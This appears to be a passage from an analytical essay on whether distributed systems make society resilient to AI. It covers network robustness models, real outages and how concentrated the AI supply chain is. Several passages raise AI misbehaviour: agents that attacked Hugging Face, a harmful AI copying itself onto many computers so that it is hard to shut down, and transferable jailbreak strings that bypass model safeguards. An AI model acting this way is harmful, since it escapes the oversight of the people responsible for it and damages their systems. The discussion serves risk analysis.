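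In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect attempts to keep AI away from bad actors to fail eventually. They want society to become more resilient instead, with protection spread over many places. To stop fraudulent emails, for example, they would rely more on email filters and web browsers than on AI models that refuse to write them. They also expect AI to help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, and Mozilla's experience with Firefox is good evidence that it can.

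Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and emerging technology, makes a more conditional case. Defenders control the systems under attack, so they can delay and obstruct intruders. CSET thinks AI could increase this advantage if it does defensive work reliably and defenders keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. Results from the AI Cyber Challenge suggest that only the better systems come close to being reliable enough. Mozilla seems to be keeping up with the discovery of flaws, but volunteer maintainers are not. CSET also warns that AI will give defenders more to protect and may concentrate information and control in a few attractive targets.

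In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) accepts that AI has helped defenders on balance so far, but gives three reasons why it could come to favour attackers.

His first reason is cost. The most capable AI systems need a lot of computing power for each task, and a defender has to protect everything while an attacker can pick one target. If a thorough search cost \$10,000 per program, a company with 1,000 programs would have to spend \$10 million to match an attacker who spent \$10,000 on one. Prices are currently much lower. AISI paid about \$85 for a full attempt at The Last Ones with Anthropic's models from late 2025 and early 2026, and estimates the cost with one cheaper, weaker open-weight model at \$1.19. But AISI also found that recent models keep improving as it spends more on them, the trend that worries Withers.

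Defenders can share the cost of finding and fixing software flaws in a way that attackers can't. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker create a convincing fake of a bank's website. One search and one patch could help the makers of all those devices, though each still has to distribute the update.

Withers's second reason is that if AI can carry out an entire attack without human help, defenders who wait for people to make decisions may react too late. The results on AISI's ranges make this more plausible than it was when he wrote in September 2025, although nobody was defending those networks.

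The third reason is reliability, and evidence from the AI Cyber Challenge supports him on this point. An attacker whose exploit fails can usually try again, but a hospital that installs a faulty patch may lose a system it needs for patients. Defenders therefore have to check AI's work more carefully than attackers do, and this checking already slows Anthropic's programme.

So far, each side is right about some defenders. Organisations that control their own code and have engineers to fix it are probably gaining on attackers, while volunteer projects and owners of neglected devices are probably losing ground. Anthropic expects other defenders to gain eventually too, after a dangerous period.

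### Measurements that would settle the question

Repeated scans of the same program would test the saturation model's prediction that defenders can fix nearly all the flaws attackers could use. If Mozilla fixes everything that each new AI model finds, later models should eventually find very little in the unchanged code. Firefox had not reached that stage in spring 2026, because the number of flaws found rose from fewer than 30 to 271 with a better AI model. If a much stronger one later found only a handful, that would be good evidence for the defenders' case. If the number kept rising, it would mean there are more flaws than defenders hope.

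Researchers could measure the value of a head start for defenders by waiting for an open-weight model to match Mythos Preview, then running it on the versions of programs that people have installed. The number of serious flaws still open would show how well defenders had used the time. Counting patches is a poor substitute because it doesn't measure how many people have installed them.

Ranges with active defenders would address Withers's point about speed. The fairest version would give both sides the same AI and budget, then raise both budgets together to test defensive scaling directly.

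None of these tests would show whether people are safer. To measure that, researchers need figures on how many organisations suffer a serious breach each year, what it costs them and how long they take to recover. Counts of known vulnerabilities can be misleading because they rise whenever people search harder. Even Rapid7's count of exploited flaws may have doubled partly because investigators got better at spotting attacks.

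### From software to physical harm

Software is in some ways the easiest thing to defend, because developers can send a patch anywhere in seconds and a victim with good backups can often restore what was lost. Vaccines take far longer to reach people, as COVID-19 showed. If defenders struggle to deliver fixes even for software, they will probably struggle more in other areas.

Attackers also find software easier to work with than the physical world. They can practise in private and copy a working exploit as easily as defenders can copy a patch. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a quick rise in cyber ability doesn't provide these. The software evidence is therefore a better guide to how quickly AI can discover weaknesses than to how much physical damage will follow.

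Cyberattacks can cause physical harm directly when the target computers control machinery. Attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 left hundreds of thousands of people without electricity. In 2015, engineers restored power within hours, partly by operating equipment by hand. CSET warns that such recoveries could become harder if manual controls are removed as AI takes over running the equipment. In 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian businesses around the world and did over \$10 billion of damage, but it did not threaten civilisation.

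Cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which surprised many experts. Withers explains that a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which makes it hard to coordinate with an army. Capable AI could remove that limit. In 3 of 10 attempts, Mythos Preview has already completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems.

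To cause a collapse, an attacker would have to disable many essential systems at once and keep them down for longer than supplies of food, water and fuel lasted. AISI's cyber ranges measure whether a model can take over a network, but not how long it could keep a power grid down while engineers tried to restore it.

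## Network models of distributed and centralised systems

The number of systems an attacker would have to disable to cause a collapse depends on how those systems are connected. According to the distribution premise, modern society and AI are spread over so many units that no single failure can be fatal. Researchers can test claims like this with network models, which consist of units and the links between them. They remove some units and count how many of the others still work.

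### Baran's communication grid

In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, worked on a communication network for the US Air Force that could survive a nuclear attack. In *On Distributed Communications* (1964), he compared three layouts. In a centralised network every station connects to one hub, so an enemy who destroys the hub cuts everybody off. A decentralised network has several hubs, each with its own stations, but an enemy can still break it by destroying a few hubs. A distributed network has no hubs and is a grid in which every station connects to several neighbours.

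Baran simulated attacks on 324 stations in an 18-by-18 grid, giving each station the same chance of being destroyed. He counted a station as surviving only if it was undamaged and still connected to the largest group of undamaged stations. He also varied the redundancy level, which is the number of links relative to the minimum needed to connect every station.

With about three times the minimum number of links (a redundancy level of three), the grid kept nearly all the surviving stations in contact even under very heavy attack. Adding links beyond three or four times the minimum gained little. But the grid had a sharp breaking point, beyond which communication deteriorated rapidly.

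The stations also needed to be able to reroute messages. When Baran instead gave each pair of stations three separate paths fixed in advance, the network did much worse, because messages could not use other surviving routes.

Choosing targets didn't help an attacker much. To cut the network in two, the attacker had to sever 32 links. If each weapon had a 50% chance of destroying its target, the attacker needed nine weapons per link, or 288 in all, to have a better than 90% chance of severing all 32. Even then, almost half the stations could still communicate with one another.

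Redundancy works this well only if the units fail independently, as Baran explained in *On Distributed Communications Networks* (1962). If three backup systems each have an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000, and a fourth reduces it to 1 in 10,000. But if there is also a 1% chance that a shared flaw disables every backup at once, the chance of total failure cannot fall below 1%, however many backups there are.

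### Networks with hubs

Most large networks grow without a designer like Baran. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two kinds of artificial network, each with 10,000 units and 20,000 links, an average of four links per unit. In a random network, any two units are equally likely to be linked, so most units have close to four links. In a scale-free network, new units are more likely to link to those that already have many links, so a few become hubs.

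They measured the average number of steps between two units. In the scale-free network, removing a random 5% of the units made no difference, because most units have few links and few routes run through them. Removing the best-connected 5% doubled the average, and removing the best-connected 18% broke the network into disconnected pieces. In the random network, random and targeted losses had similar effects on the average, because no unit was much more important than the others.

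Albert and colleagues found the same weakness in a map of 6,209 of the separate networks that make up the Internet. Removing 2.5% of them at random did not change the average distance between the rest, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. Removing about 3% of the networks, again the best-connected ones, broke the map into pieces, though this was fewer than 200 networks.

According to the review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, food webs broke up after losing about 20% of their species, starting with the best connected, but survived random losses of up to about 95%. This only partly supports Alex, the reader who told Smart that losing one pollinator could ruin an ecosystem. Well-connected species do matter most, but the webs broke up only after losing many of them. But a food web can stay connected while losing a species people depend on, such as a crop's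 only pollinator.

### Is the Internet really built that way?

Engineers have good reasons not to put hubs in the middle of the Internet, as Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) pointed out in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*. A router, the device that forwards data, can handle only so much traffic, so it can have many slow links or a few fast ones. Long-distance cables are expensive, so companies build few and send a lot of traffic through each. The routers in the core therefore have a few fast links. Routers with many links are at the edge, where they gather slow connections from homes and offices, and losing one cuts off only its own users. Doyle and colleagues confirmed this pattern in Abilene, an American academic network that published exact details of its equipment.

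Researchers built small model networks that had the same numbers of links per unit but arranged them differently. One had hubs at its centre and another resembled Abilene. The Abilene-like network could carry more than 100 times as much traffic as the hub network, and it still outperformed the intact hub network after losing many of its routers. So counting the links on each unit is not enough to show whether a network has critical hubs.

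The two groups studied partly different things. Albert and colleagues mapped connections between whole networks, whereas Doyle and colleagues studied individual routers. But *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology*, which used three maps of connections between networks, also concluded that the number of links per unit does not determine robustness. The arrangement of the best-connected units also mattered, and its effect depended on the units' spare capacity.

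Doyle and colleagues think the Internet's real weakness is components that "fail on", meaning that they keep running while they do harm, such as computers infected with a worm. These components use the same rules and connections that make the Internet reliable. The Internet copes very well with components that "fail off", or stop working, because other components route around them.

This distinction matters more for AI than the argument about hubs. Spare units protect against an AI system that stops working, but not against one that keeps working towards the wrong goal. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 failed in the second way. If they had all crashed instead, they would at worst have spoiled a test.

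### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need communication networks to control them, and communication networks need electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues modelled two such networks, A and B. Each unit in A depends on one partner in B, and the partner depends on it in return. A cascade then unfolds in steps:

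1. A random share of the units in A fail, and their partners in B fail with them.
2. These losses cut some other units in A off from the largest connected group. They stop working too, and so do their partners in B.
3. B now has gaps of its own, which isolate more of its units and disable their partners in A.
4. The failures go back and forth until no more units become isolated.

Let $p$ be the share of units that survive the first blow, $k$ the average number of links per unit and $S$ the share still working at the end. If the links are random, a unit has a chance of $e^{-kS}$ that none of its links lead to the working group. For one network on its own,

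$$S=p\,(1-e^{-kS}).$$

With two networks, a unit has to be connected in its own network and its partner has to be connected in the other, so the bracket counts twice:

$$S=p\,(1-e^{-kS})^2.$$

The single network has a working group only if $p$ is above $1/k$. With four links per unit, that is 25%, so it falls apart after losing 75% of its units. For the two networks, Buldyrev and colleagues found a threshold of $2.4554/k$, or about 61%, so they fall apart after losing only 39%. Solving the equations for different initial losses gives the share of units still working at the end:

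| Units lost in the first blow | One network | Two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0 |
| 70% | 9% | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 |

The single network shrinks gradually, so very little of it is left when it breaks. The two interdependent networks still have about 31% of their units working at the threshold, and a slightly larger loss leaves none. Anyone who judged their safety by how well they had coped with earlier losses would get little warning. Operators might have some time to react, though, because cascades take many more rounds when the loss is close to the threshold.

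Hubs are a further disadvantage in this model. A single network with hubs survives random losses well, but when two networks depend on each other, a hub may depend on a partner with only one or two links, and it fails if that partner is cut off. Buldyrev and colleagues compared networks with an average of four links per node and found that those with more uneven numbers of links broke down after fewer random losses.

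The model exaggerates the danger in some ways, because every unit depends completely on a partner and has no battery, spare supplier or manual control. Some of the same physicists later found that the networks fail gradually rather than suddenly if few enough units depend on the other network. The 39% figure is therefore not a safety limit for any real power grid. The more general result is that two networks can be fragile together even when each looks robust to its own operators.

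### May's limit on complexity

Interdependence is only one way in which connections can make a system fragile. In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, asked whether an ecosystem becomes more or less stable as it grows more complex. By stable he meant that the numbers of each species return to normal after a small disturbance. He supposed that each species would do this by itself, at a rate of 1, and then added random effects between species. For a large ecosystem, he found that it is almost certainly stable if

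$$\sigma\sqrt{SC}<1,$$

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1. Here $S$ is the number of species, $C$ is the chance that one species directly affects another, and $\sigma$ is the typical strength of an effect. The random effects change the ecosystem's rates of return by up to about $\sigma\sqrt{SC}$. Once this exceeds 1, it can outweigh the species' own tendency to recover, and some disturbances grow instead of dying out.

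Suppose there are 100 species, each affects a tenth of the others, and the typical interaction strength is 0.25. Then $\sigma\sqrt{SC}=0.25\times\sqrt{10}\approx0.79$, and the ecosystem is stable. With 200 species it is $0.25\times\sqrt{20}\approx1.12$, and the ecosystem is unstable, although no interaction has become stronger. The limit is 160 species, where $\sigma\sqrt{SC}$ reaches 1.

Dividing a system into separate blocks can make it more stable. May used earlier computer experiments to show that random communities of 12 species, with 15% of the possible links, were almost never stable. When the same number of links joined the species into three separate groups of four, 35% of the communities were stable. The complexity premise is that any growth in connections is a gain, which leaves out the effect of how the connections are arranged.

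### Why real ecosystems escape the limit

Rainforests and coral reefs have hundreds or thousands of species and have lasted a very long time, so May's random model must leave something out. To find out what, *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* (Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues, 2016) used data on 116 real food webs to calculate how strongly species would have to limit their own numbers for each web to be stable. The required self-limitation was unrelated to how many species a web had, how many links joined them or how strong the links were.

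Two features of the food webs explained most of this. Most interactions were weak, with only a few strong ones, and the effects of predator and prey on each other were opposite in direction and related in size. For example, more foxes means fewer rabbits, which in turn means fewer foxes. When Jacquet and colleagues replaced the real strengths with random values from a bell curve, more complex webs became less stable, as May had predicted, and complexity explained 64% of the differences in stability. When they removed only the relation between the paired effects, complexity explained 20%.

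Findings on weak interactions conflict. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* also found that predator–prey relations are stabilising, but it proved that stability is less likely when a large majority of interactions are weak. The results may differ because the proof concerns very large systems, while the 116 food webs had only 6 to 54 species (or groups of similar species).

Other ecologists have tried to reverse May's conclusion. In *Diversity begets stability* (2024), each population's growth per head slows as the population gets larger, which makes ecosystems with more species more stable. Aguadé-Gorgorió, Lajaaiti and colleagues (2025) object in *Unpacking sublinear growth* that this assumption also makes growth per head infinitely fast as a population approaches zero, so no species can die out. When they changed the model so that any species with fewer than two individuals went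 extinct, diversity still made the system more stable, but many species disappeared, so the system's stability did not ensure that each species survived.

According to *Higher-order interactions in random Lotka-Volterra communities* (2024), the numbers change in most extensions of May's model, but too much complexity is still destabilising. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (2026) disputes May's broad conclusion, using methods that work from a system's actual structure instead of assuming random links.

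The implications for human society are unclear. Trade makes companies depend on each other in a way that looks more like mutualism, in which both species benefit, than like predation. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* found mutualism destabilising, because a loss on one side also hurts the other. But companies can find new suppliers, and governments can rescue them, so we shouldn't expect a model of ecosystems to predict how an economy behaves. May's result mainly shows that complexity alone does not make a system stable.

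### Banks that share their losses

In a 2013 post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Acemoglu described a similar argument among economists about banks. Some thought that more links between banks make the system safer, because no bank is too exposed to a small number of other banks. Others thought that links spread trouble like an epidemic.

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, showed that the effect of dense connections between banks depends on the size of the shock. When losses are small, dense connections make the system more stable because many banks share the losses. When losses exceed a certain size, the same connections spread them and make the system more fragile.

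In a much simplified version, ten banks each have \$10 billion in reserves, and one of them makes a loss. If all ten share the loss equally, a \$60 billion loss costs each bank \$6 billion and they all survive, but a \$150 billion loss costs each \$15 billion and they all fail. If the bank shared its losses with only one partner, both would fail in either case, but the other eight would be unaffected. Small losses are much more common than large ones, so the densely connected system would have the better record for most of its history, until a large loss caused every bank to fail together.

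Banks won't necessarily choose the safer arrangement. In their working paper, Acemoglu and colleagues found that banks consider how their choices affect their immediate creditors but not the rest of the network. Companies that adopt AI may have the same incentives. Each company may do best by choosing the most popular model, even if they would be safer as a group using different ones.

### What matters more than being distributed

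All these models contain many units, and some have no centre at all, but they behave very differently under stress. Five things tell us more about a system's safety than whether people call it distributed:

| Variable | What to ask | Example from the world economy |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Could one cause stop many units at once? | A sharp rise in fuel prices affects farms, ships and factories everywhere |
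| Diversity | How many different designs or sources are there? | Wheat, rice and maize supply over 40% of the calories people eat |
| Spare capacity | Could the remaining units do the work of those that fail? | A factory that keeps two days' worth of parts saves money but soon stops if deliveries do |
| Hidden dependence | What do all the units need from outside? | Rival chipmakers buy their most advanced printing machines from one Dutch company, ASML |
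| Type of threat | Are the losses random, or does somebody choose the targets? | A storm closes whatever port is in its path, but an enemy would choose the busiest |

In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (2025), Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues treat the world economy and the societies around it as a single global system. They criticise early research on catastrophes for often equating the risk with the hazard, such as an asteroid or a virus, and neglecting vulnerability, which is how badly society would respond. A drought is much more dangerous if countries have no grain in reserve and their neighbours stop exporting.

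Arnscheidt and colleagues draw on earlier work that identified three long-term trends in the global system: human activity is growing in scale, connections are increasing and diversity is falling. According to that work, crises would develop in three ways. Stress can build up slowly and then cause a sudden break, several stresses can hit at the same time, or one failure can cascade through other systems.

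If these trends are real, food supplies may behave like the banks in the model. A country with a bad harvest can now import food, so local famines should become rarer. But a shock that cut harvests everywhere would leave no country with much to sell, and people who had come to rely on imports would be worse off than those who had always grown their own food. Fewer deaths from local disasters are therefore compatible with a greater risk of a global one. Arnscheidt and colleagues offer a way of thinking about such risks but do not measure them, and nobody knows how large a shock the world economy could absorb.

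Smart's expectation that millions of personal AIs will keep one another in check depends heavily on their diversity. Suppose each unit in one of Buldyrev's two networks uses one of three AI models, assigned at random in equal numbers. A flaw that disabled one model would stop a third of the units, and after the cascade about half of each network would still work. If there were only two models, the same flaw would stop half the units, and both networks would fail completely. There could be millions of units in both cases, so we learn little from the number of personal AIs unless we also know how many models they run on.

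An AI system that chose its targets would be more dangerous than a random fault of the same size, at least where there are critical units to attack. Mapping hidden dependencies takes people a lot of work, and AI could do it much faster. Defenders could use the same map to add backups before an attack, but building a second ASML would take far longer than making the map.

Distribution can also protect the attacker. Baran designed his grid so that an enemy could not shut it down by destroying any one part. If a harmful AI system copied itself onto thousands of computers with different owners, the people trying to stop it would face the same problem as Baran's enemy. They would have to find and switch off most of the copies, or attack something all the copies needed. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is easier to stop, as long as the developer notices the problem and is willing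 to act.

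## Real failures compared by how centralised the system was

Investigators have documented four recent failures in enough detail to compare with the models. These cases show what the failed parts had in common and who was able to repair them. We can't use them to estimate how often distributed systems fail, because inquiries cover only the systems that failed.

| Case | What failed | How far it spread | Recovery |
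|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | One faulty file sent to many computers | 8.5 million Windows devices worldwide | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, ten days to get about 99% of computers back |
| Amazon cloud outage, October 2025 | The automatic directory for a database service | Thousands of websites and apps | 14.5 hours |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Voltage control | Mainland Spain and Portugal, and briefly a corner of France | Under 19 hours for nearly all Spanish demand |
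| Attacks on Ukraine's grid, since 2022 | Power stations, substations and lines | Most of the country, in changing places | Hours to weeks, with new attacks during repairs |

### One file on millions of computers

CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon that watches business computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends Falcon small files describing new attack techniques to look for.

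CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a template that listed 21 inputs for one kind of file when Falcon supplied only 20. For months this did no harm because no file of that kind required Falcon to check the 21st input. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a file that did. Falcon tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking software had approved the file because it was also written for 21 inputs.

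Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that CrowdStrike's update affected less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of those machines belonged to organisations that run critical services, so the disruption was disproportionately large.

The computers had many owners, but all took files from one company, CrowdStrike. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the fault did not affect Mac and Linux machines, or Windows machines that were offline until the company withdrew the file. Customers could already choose to run an older version of Falcon as a precaution, but they could not do this for these small files. CrowdStrike now sends them out in stages. If it had started with 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, the fault would have reached about 85,000 computers.

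CrowdStrike could withdraw the file quickly because it controlled updates centrally, but this did little for machines that had already crashed. Staff had to repair each one by hand unless their administrators could automate the work, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*.

### Three backups with the same bug

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, had built redundancy into the part that failed. Many AWS products rely on a database service called DynamoDB, and a directory tells other computers where to find it. Three copies of one program keep the directory up to date, each in a separate location. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two of them collided in northern Virginia late on 19 October 2025:

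1. The first copy checked that its plan for the directory was newer than the one in use, then ran into long delays.
2. The second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The first copy, relying on its outdated check, wrote its old plan over the new one.
4. The second copy deleted that old plan, leaving the directory entry empty.

None of the three copies could repair the entry, so engineers had to do it by hand. This was a common-mode failure because all three ran the same flawed program. The bug could cause trouble only if there were at least two copies.

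Engineers restored the directory in under three hours, but that was only about a fifth of the way through the outage. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had been losing track of them, and when it tried to register them all again, there were so many that registrations expired before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually solved it by limiting new requests and restarting parts of the system. Later, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service, and engineers had to switch off that safeguard too.

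Being spread out did help some customers. Programs already running on rented servers kept running, and companies with copies of their databases in other regions could still use them. But some customers outside Virginia couldn't sign in to Redshift, another AWS database product, because it depended on a service there. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, then locked out legitimate users because an account system was returning wrong answers. AWS had prepared for that system to stop responding, but not for it to return wrong answers, which Doyle and colleagues call "failing on".

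### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

In the Iberian blackout, the shared weakness was a set of rules and settings used at many separate power plants. More than 50 million people lost electricity on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and attributes it to several interacting causes.

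The main problem was high voltage. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, energy that moves back and forth in the grid without doing useful work. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, whatever the voltage was. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose.

Generators also have switches that disconnect them if the voltage gets too high, to protect the owner's equipment. Each disconnection removed some absorption, which raised the voltage further and triggered more switches, until the grid collapsed. The grid lost 355 megawatts (MW) near Granada at 12:32:57, another 727 MW near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across several provinces in the two seconds after that.

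Rooftop solar panels were also switching off, but local distribution companies had no actual production data for generators below 1 MW, according to pv magazine, which made the situation harder to see. Operators had equipment that could absorb more reactive power, but they had to connect it by hand, and only about 58% of its capacity was connected at 12:32. Automatic emergency plans disconnected customers as intended, but they were meant mainly for a shortage of generation, so they couldn't stop a cascade driven by high voltage.

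UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects some commentators' claims that the cause was renewable energy or a lack of inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that several large conventional plants had also absorbed less reactive power than they should have. A return to big power stations would therefore not by itself have prevented the failure. The panel wants generators to respond automatically to local voltage, which would make voltage control more local but subject to common, enforced rules.

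The lines to France disconnected within seconds, which limited the damage and left the rest of Europe almost unaffected. Engineers then shortened the blackout by using the lines from France and Morocco to bring power back. They also tried to restart parts of Spain independently, but several attempts failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and these regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 7 the next morning.

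### Ukraine's grid under attack

Russia knows Ukraine's power grid from Soviet times and deliberately attacks the parts whose loss does the most harm, especially substations, which connect power stations to power lines and are slow and expensive to replace. The International Energy Agency's *Energy System Resilience* cites Ukrainian government figures of 4,500 attacks on energy infrastructure in 2025, using 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones. Households went without power for 1,951 hours that year, more than a fifth of the time. In mid-January 2026 the country needed about 18 gigawatts and could supply roughly 11.

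Building more power stations does not solve this if electricity can't get through the substations. Outlook India's *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity* reports that in early November 2026 Kyiv and several other regions had serious shortages because of strikes on the grid, although President Zelenskyy said Ukraine was generating more electricity than it used. On 20 November Russia hit a substation in western Ukraine that carries power from two nuclear and two thermal plants. That night's strikes forced nuclear plants to reduce their output, and the grid operator imposed rolling outages in western regions. But in Kyiv Independent's *Russia targets Europe's largest substation in mass energy attack on Ukraine*, a Ukrainian energy expert said that even heavy damage to the substation would not critically reduce electricity imports.

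Ukraine's grid as a whole has survived. *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the country avoided a system collapse in the winter of 2025–26 but remained highly vulnerable. Repair has mattered at least as much as design. UA.News' *DTEK Set a Record* reported that the energy company DTEK restored power to nearly 8 million households in November 2026, a monthly record. Nearly 4 million of these were in the Odesa region, which has far fewer households than that, so the count must include many homes that lost power several times.

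Ukraine is also building smaller power stations, which are harder to hit and easier to restore. It added 762 MW of small gas-fired generation in 2025, according to an expert interviewed for UATV's *Decentralised Ukrainian Energy*. That is about a ninth of the January shortfall, so decentralisation has so far done little to keep the grid going.

The IEA recommends standard equipment because crews can repair damage much faster when spare parts fit everywhere. It also warns that a distributed grid of small units gives hackers thousands of possible ways in. Identical equipment helps against missiles, which destroy one site at a time, but it could be a serious weakness in a cyberattack, since a method that worked at one site might work at all of them.

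### Did societies that shared power cope better?

After a blackout, the government and the repair crews are still there. Researchers have studied much older disasters to find out which kinds of political organisation survive when the government and repair crews are in danger too.

In *Social Resilience to Climate-Related Disasters in Ancient Societies* (2018), the archaeologist Peter Peregrine studied 33 societies around the time of 22 climate disasters. He tested whether societies cope better when more people take part in politics, and whether they cope better when they enforce social norms strictly. He scored participation from traces of how leaders ruled. For example, rich graves and portraits of individual rulers suggest that a few people held power, while leaders who lived much like everyone else suggest that more people shared it. He measured resilience by how little things such as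 population, health, conflict and the organisation of settlements changed after the disaster.

Societies with wider participation changed less, while the evidence for an effect of strict norms was weaker. With only 33 societies, the size of the effect is uncertain. A correlation must reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant, and even a measured correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. The measures of participation and change may also overlap. A society that never built palaces cannot stop building them, so its disasters may leave fainter traces. And a community that survived a drought by moving and reorganising would score badly, even though it had adapted.

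In *Moral Collapse and State Failure* (2020), Richard Blanton and three colleagues compared 30 premodern states that earlier research had scored on how far the state provided public goods, ran a capable administration and held rulers to account. Well-governed states lasted slightly longer at best, and they tended to collapse more severely when they failed. The paper examines four of them closely: the Roman Empire, Ming China, Mughal India and Venice. Blanton and colleagues argue that people in such states came to depend on public services and on leaders who kept to shared principles. When leaders abandoned those principles, trust and tax payments declined, and the services failed.

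The two findings are compatible. Peregrine measured how well societies withstood a shock from outside, whereas Blanton and colleagues looked at what happened after a state had failed, often through the fault of its own leaders. Wider participation could make failure less likely but more severe. Thirty states are too few to estimate either effect precisely, and judging how severe a failure was is partly subjective.

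Neither study tests the distribution premise directly, because both measure participation (who has a say) rather than decentralisation (where the work is done). Venice gave many nobles a share in government but ran its affairs from one city. A medieval kingdom split among dozens of lords, each ruling his own land without consulting anyone, would have been decentralised but would not have scored highly for participation. Similarly, millions of people can use an AI system without any influence over it.

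### How distributed is AI?

AI has hundreds of millions of users, but a few companies supply most of what it needs. For the figures below, TrendForce estimated the share of contract chipmaking, Synergy Research Group estimated the share of cloud spending, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated the share of chips in use. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated the share for models.

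| What AI needs | Main suppliers | Their share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines to print the most advanced chips | ASML | All |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC | About 70% of revenue, mid-2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all |
| AI chips in use | Nvidia | Over 60% of computing power, around the start of 2026 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Just over 60% of spending, late 2025 |
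| Models that businesses build into their own software | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 88% of spending, 2025 |

AI computing is also concentrated geographically. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues studied about 500 large machines and found that the United States had around 75% of the computing power and China 15%. Companies owned 80% of the total computing power studied, up from 40% in 2019. These machines made up 10–20% of the world total, so the true shares could differ somewhat.

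If ASML or TSMC stopped work tomorrow, existing chips would keep running for years and the shortage would develop slowly, whereas if a model provider's service failed, everyone who relied on it would lose it at once. Menlo put Anthropic's share at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%, about as concentrated as a market with three or four equal suppliers. Businesses can protect themselves by keeping a second provider ready, but only if it has enough spare capacity when everybody switches on the same day.

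### Smart's figures for local AI

Smart expects this concentration to disappear. He attributes to Epoch AI an estimate that computing by local, organisational and personal models is growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for large corporate and state platforms. He also attributes to Epoch a projection that locally controlled AI will be more capable than centralised AI by 2031.

Smart names no report for either claim, and Epoch's best-known estimates measure other things. In 2024 Epoch estimated that the computing used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, which may be the source of Smart's 5. But that figure describes individual training runs, not all the computing that big platforms do. In 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less earlier. That supports Smart's view that people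 will have capable AI of their own, but local models that stay a year behind the leading ones will never overtake them. His 20-fold figure has no identifiable source, so it can't support the distribution premise.

The growth rates would also be very hard to sustain. Over five years, 5-fold annual growth would multiply computing by about 3,000, and 20-fold growth would multiply it by 3.2 million. People already buy more than a billion phones a year, and each new model is only somewhat faster than the last. Local AI could grow 20-fold in a year from a very small base, as people start to use chips they already own, but it couldn't keep up that pace for long.

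Even if Smart's figures were right, local AI would still depend on the same few chip suppliers. Some of it would not be local, because he expects people to run their personal AIs in "a secure private cloud, provided by major AI providers". An outage like the one at AWS could disable millions of personal AIs at once.

### Copies share their flaws

Every copy of a model has the same parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so an instruction that tricks one copy into ignoring its rules will usually work on the others. Copies do not always act alike, because they receive different inputs and their outputs are partly random. About 500 of the roughly 1,200 agents did not take part in the attack on Hugging Face.

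Different models can share flaws too. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used freely available models to find strings of text that made those models answer harmful requests. They then tried the strings on commercial models they had not used in the search. The best version worked about 88% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 54% on GPT-4, but only 2% on Claude 2, which suggests that diversity can help. These models are now old, and developers have since added defences.

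Smart does recommend some diversity through his "two-source rule", which is to consult at least two competing AIs on any critical decision and pause if they disagree. How well this works depends on how often both make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

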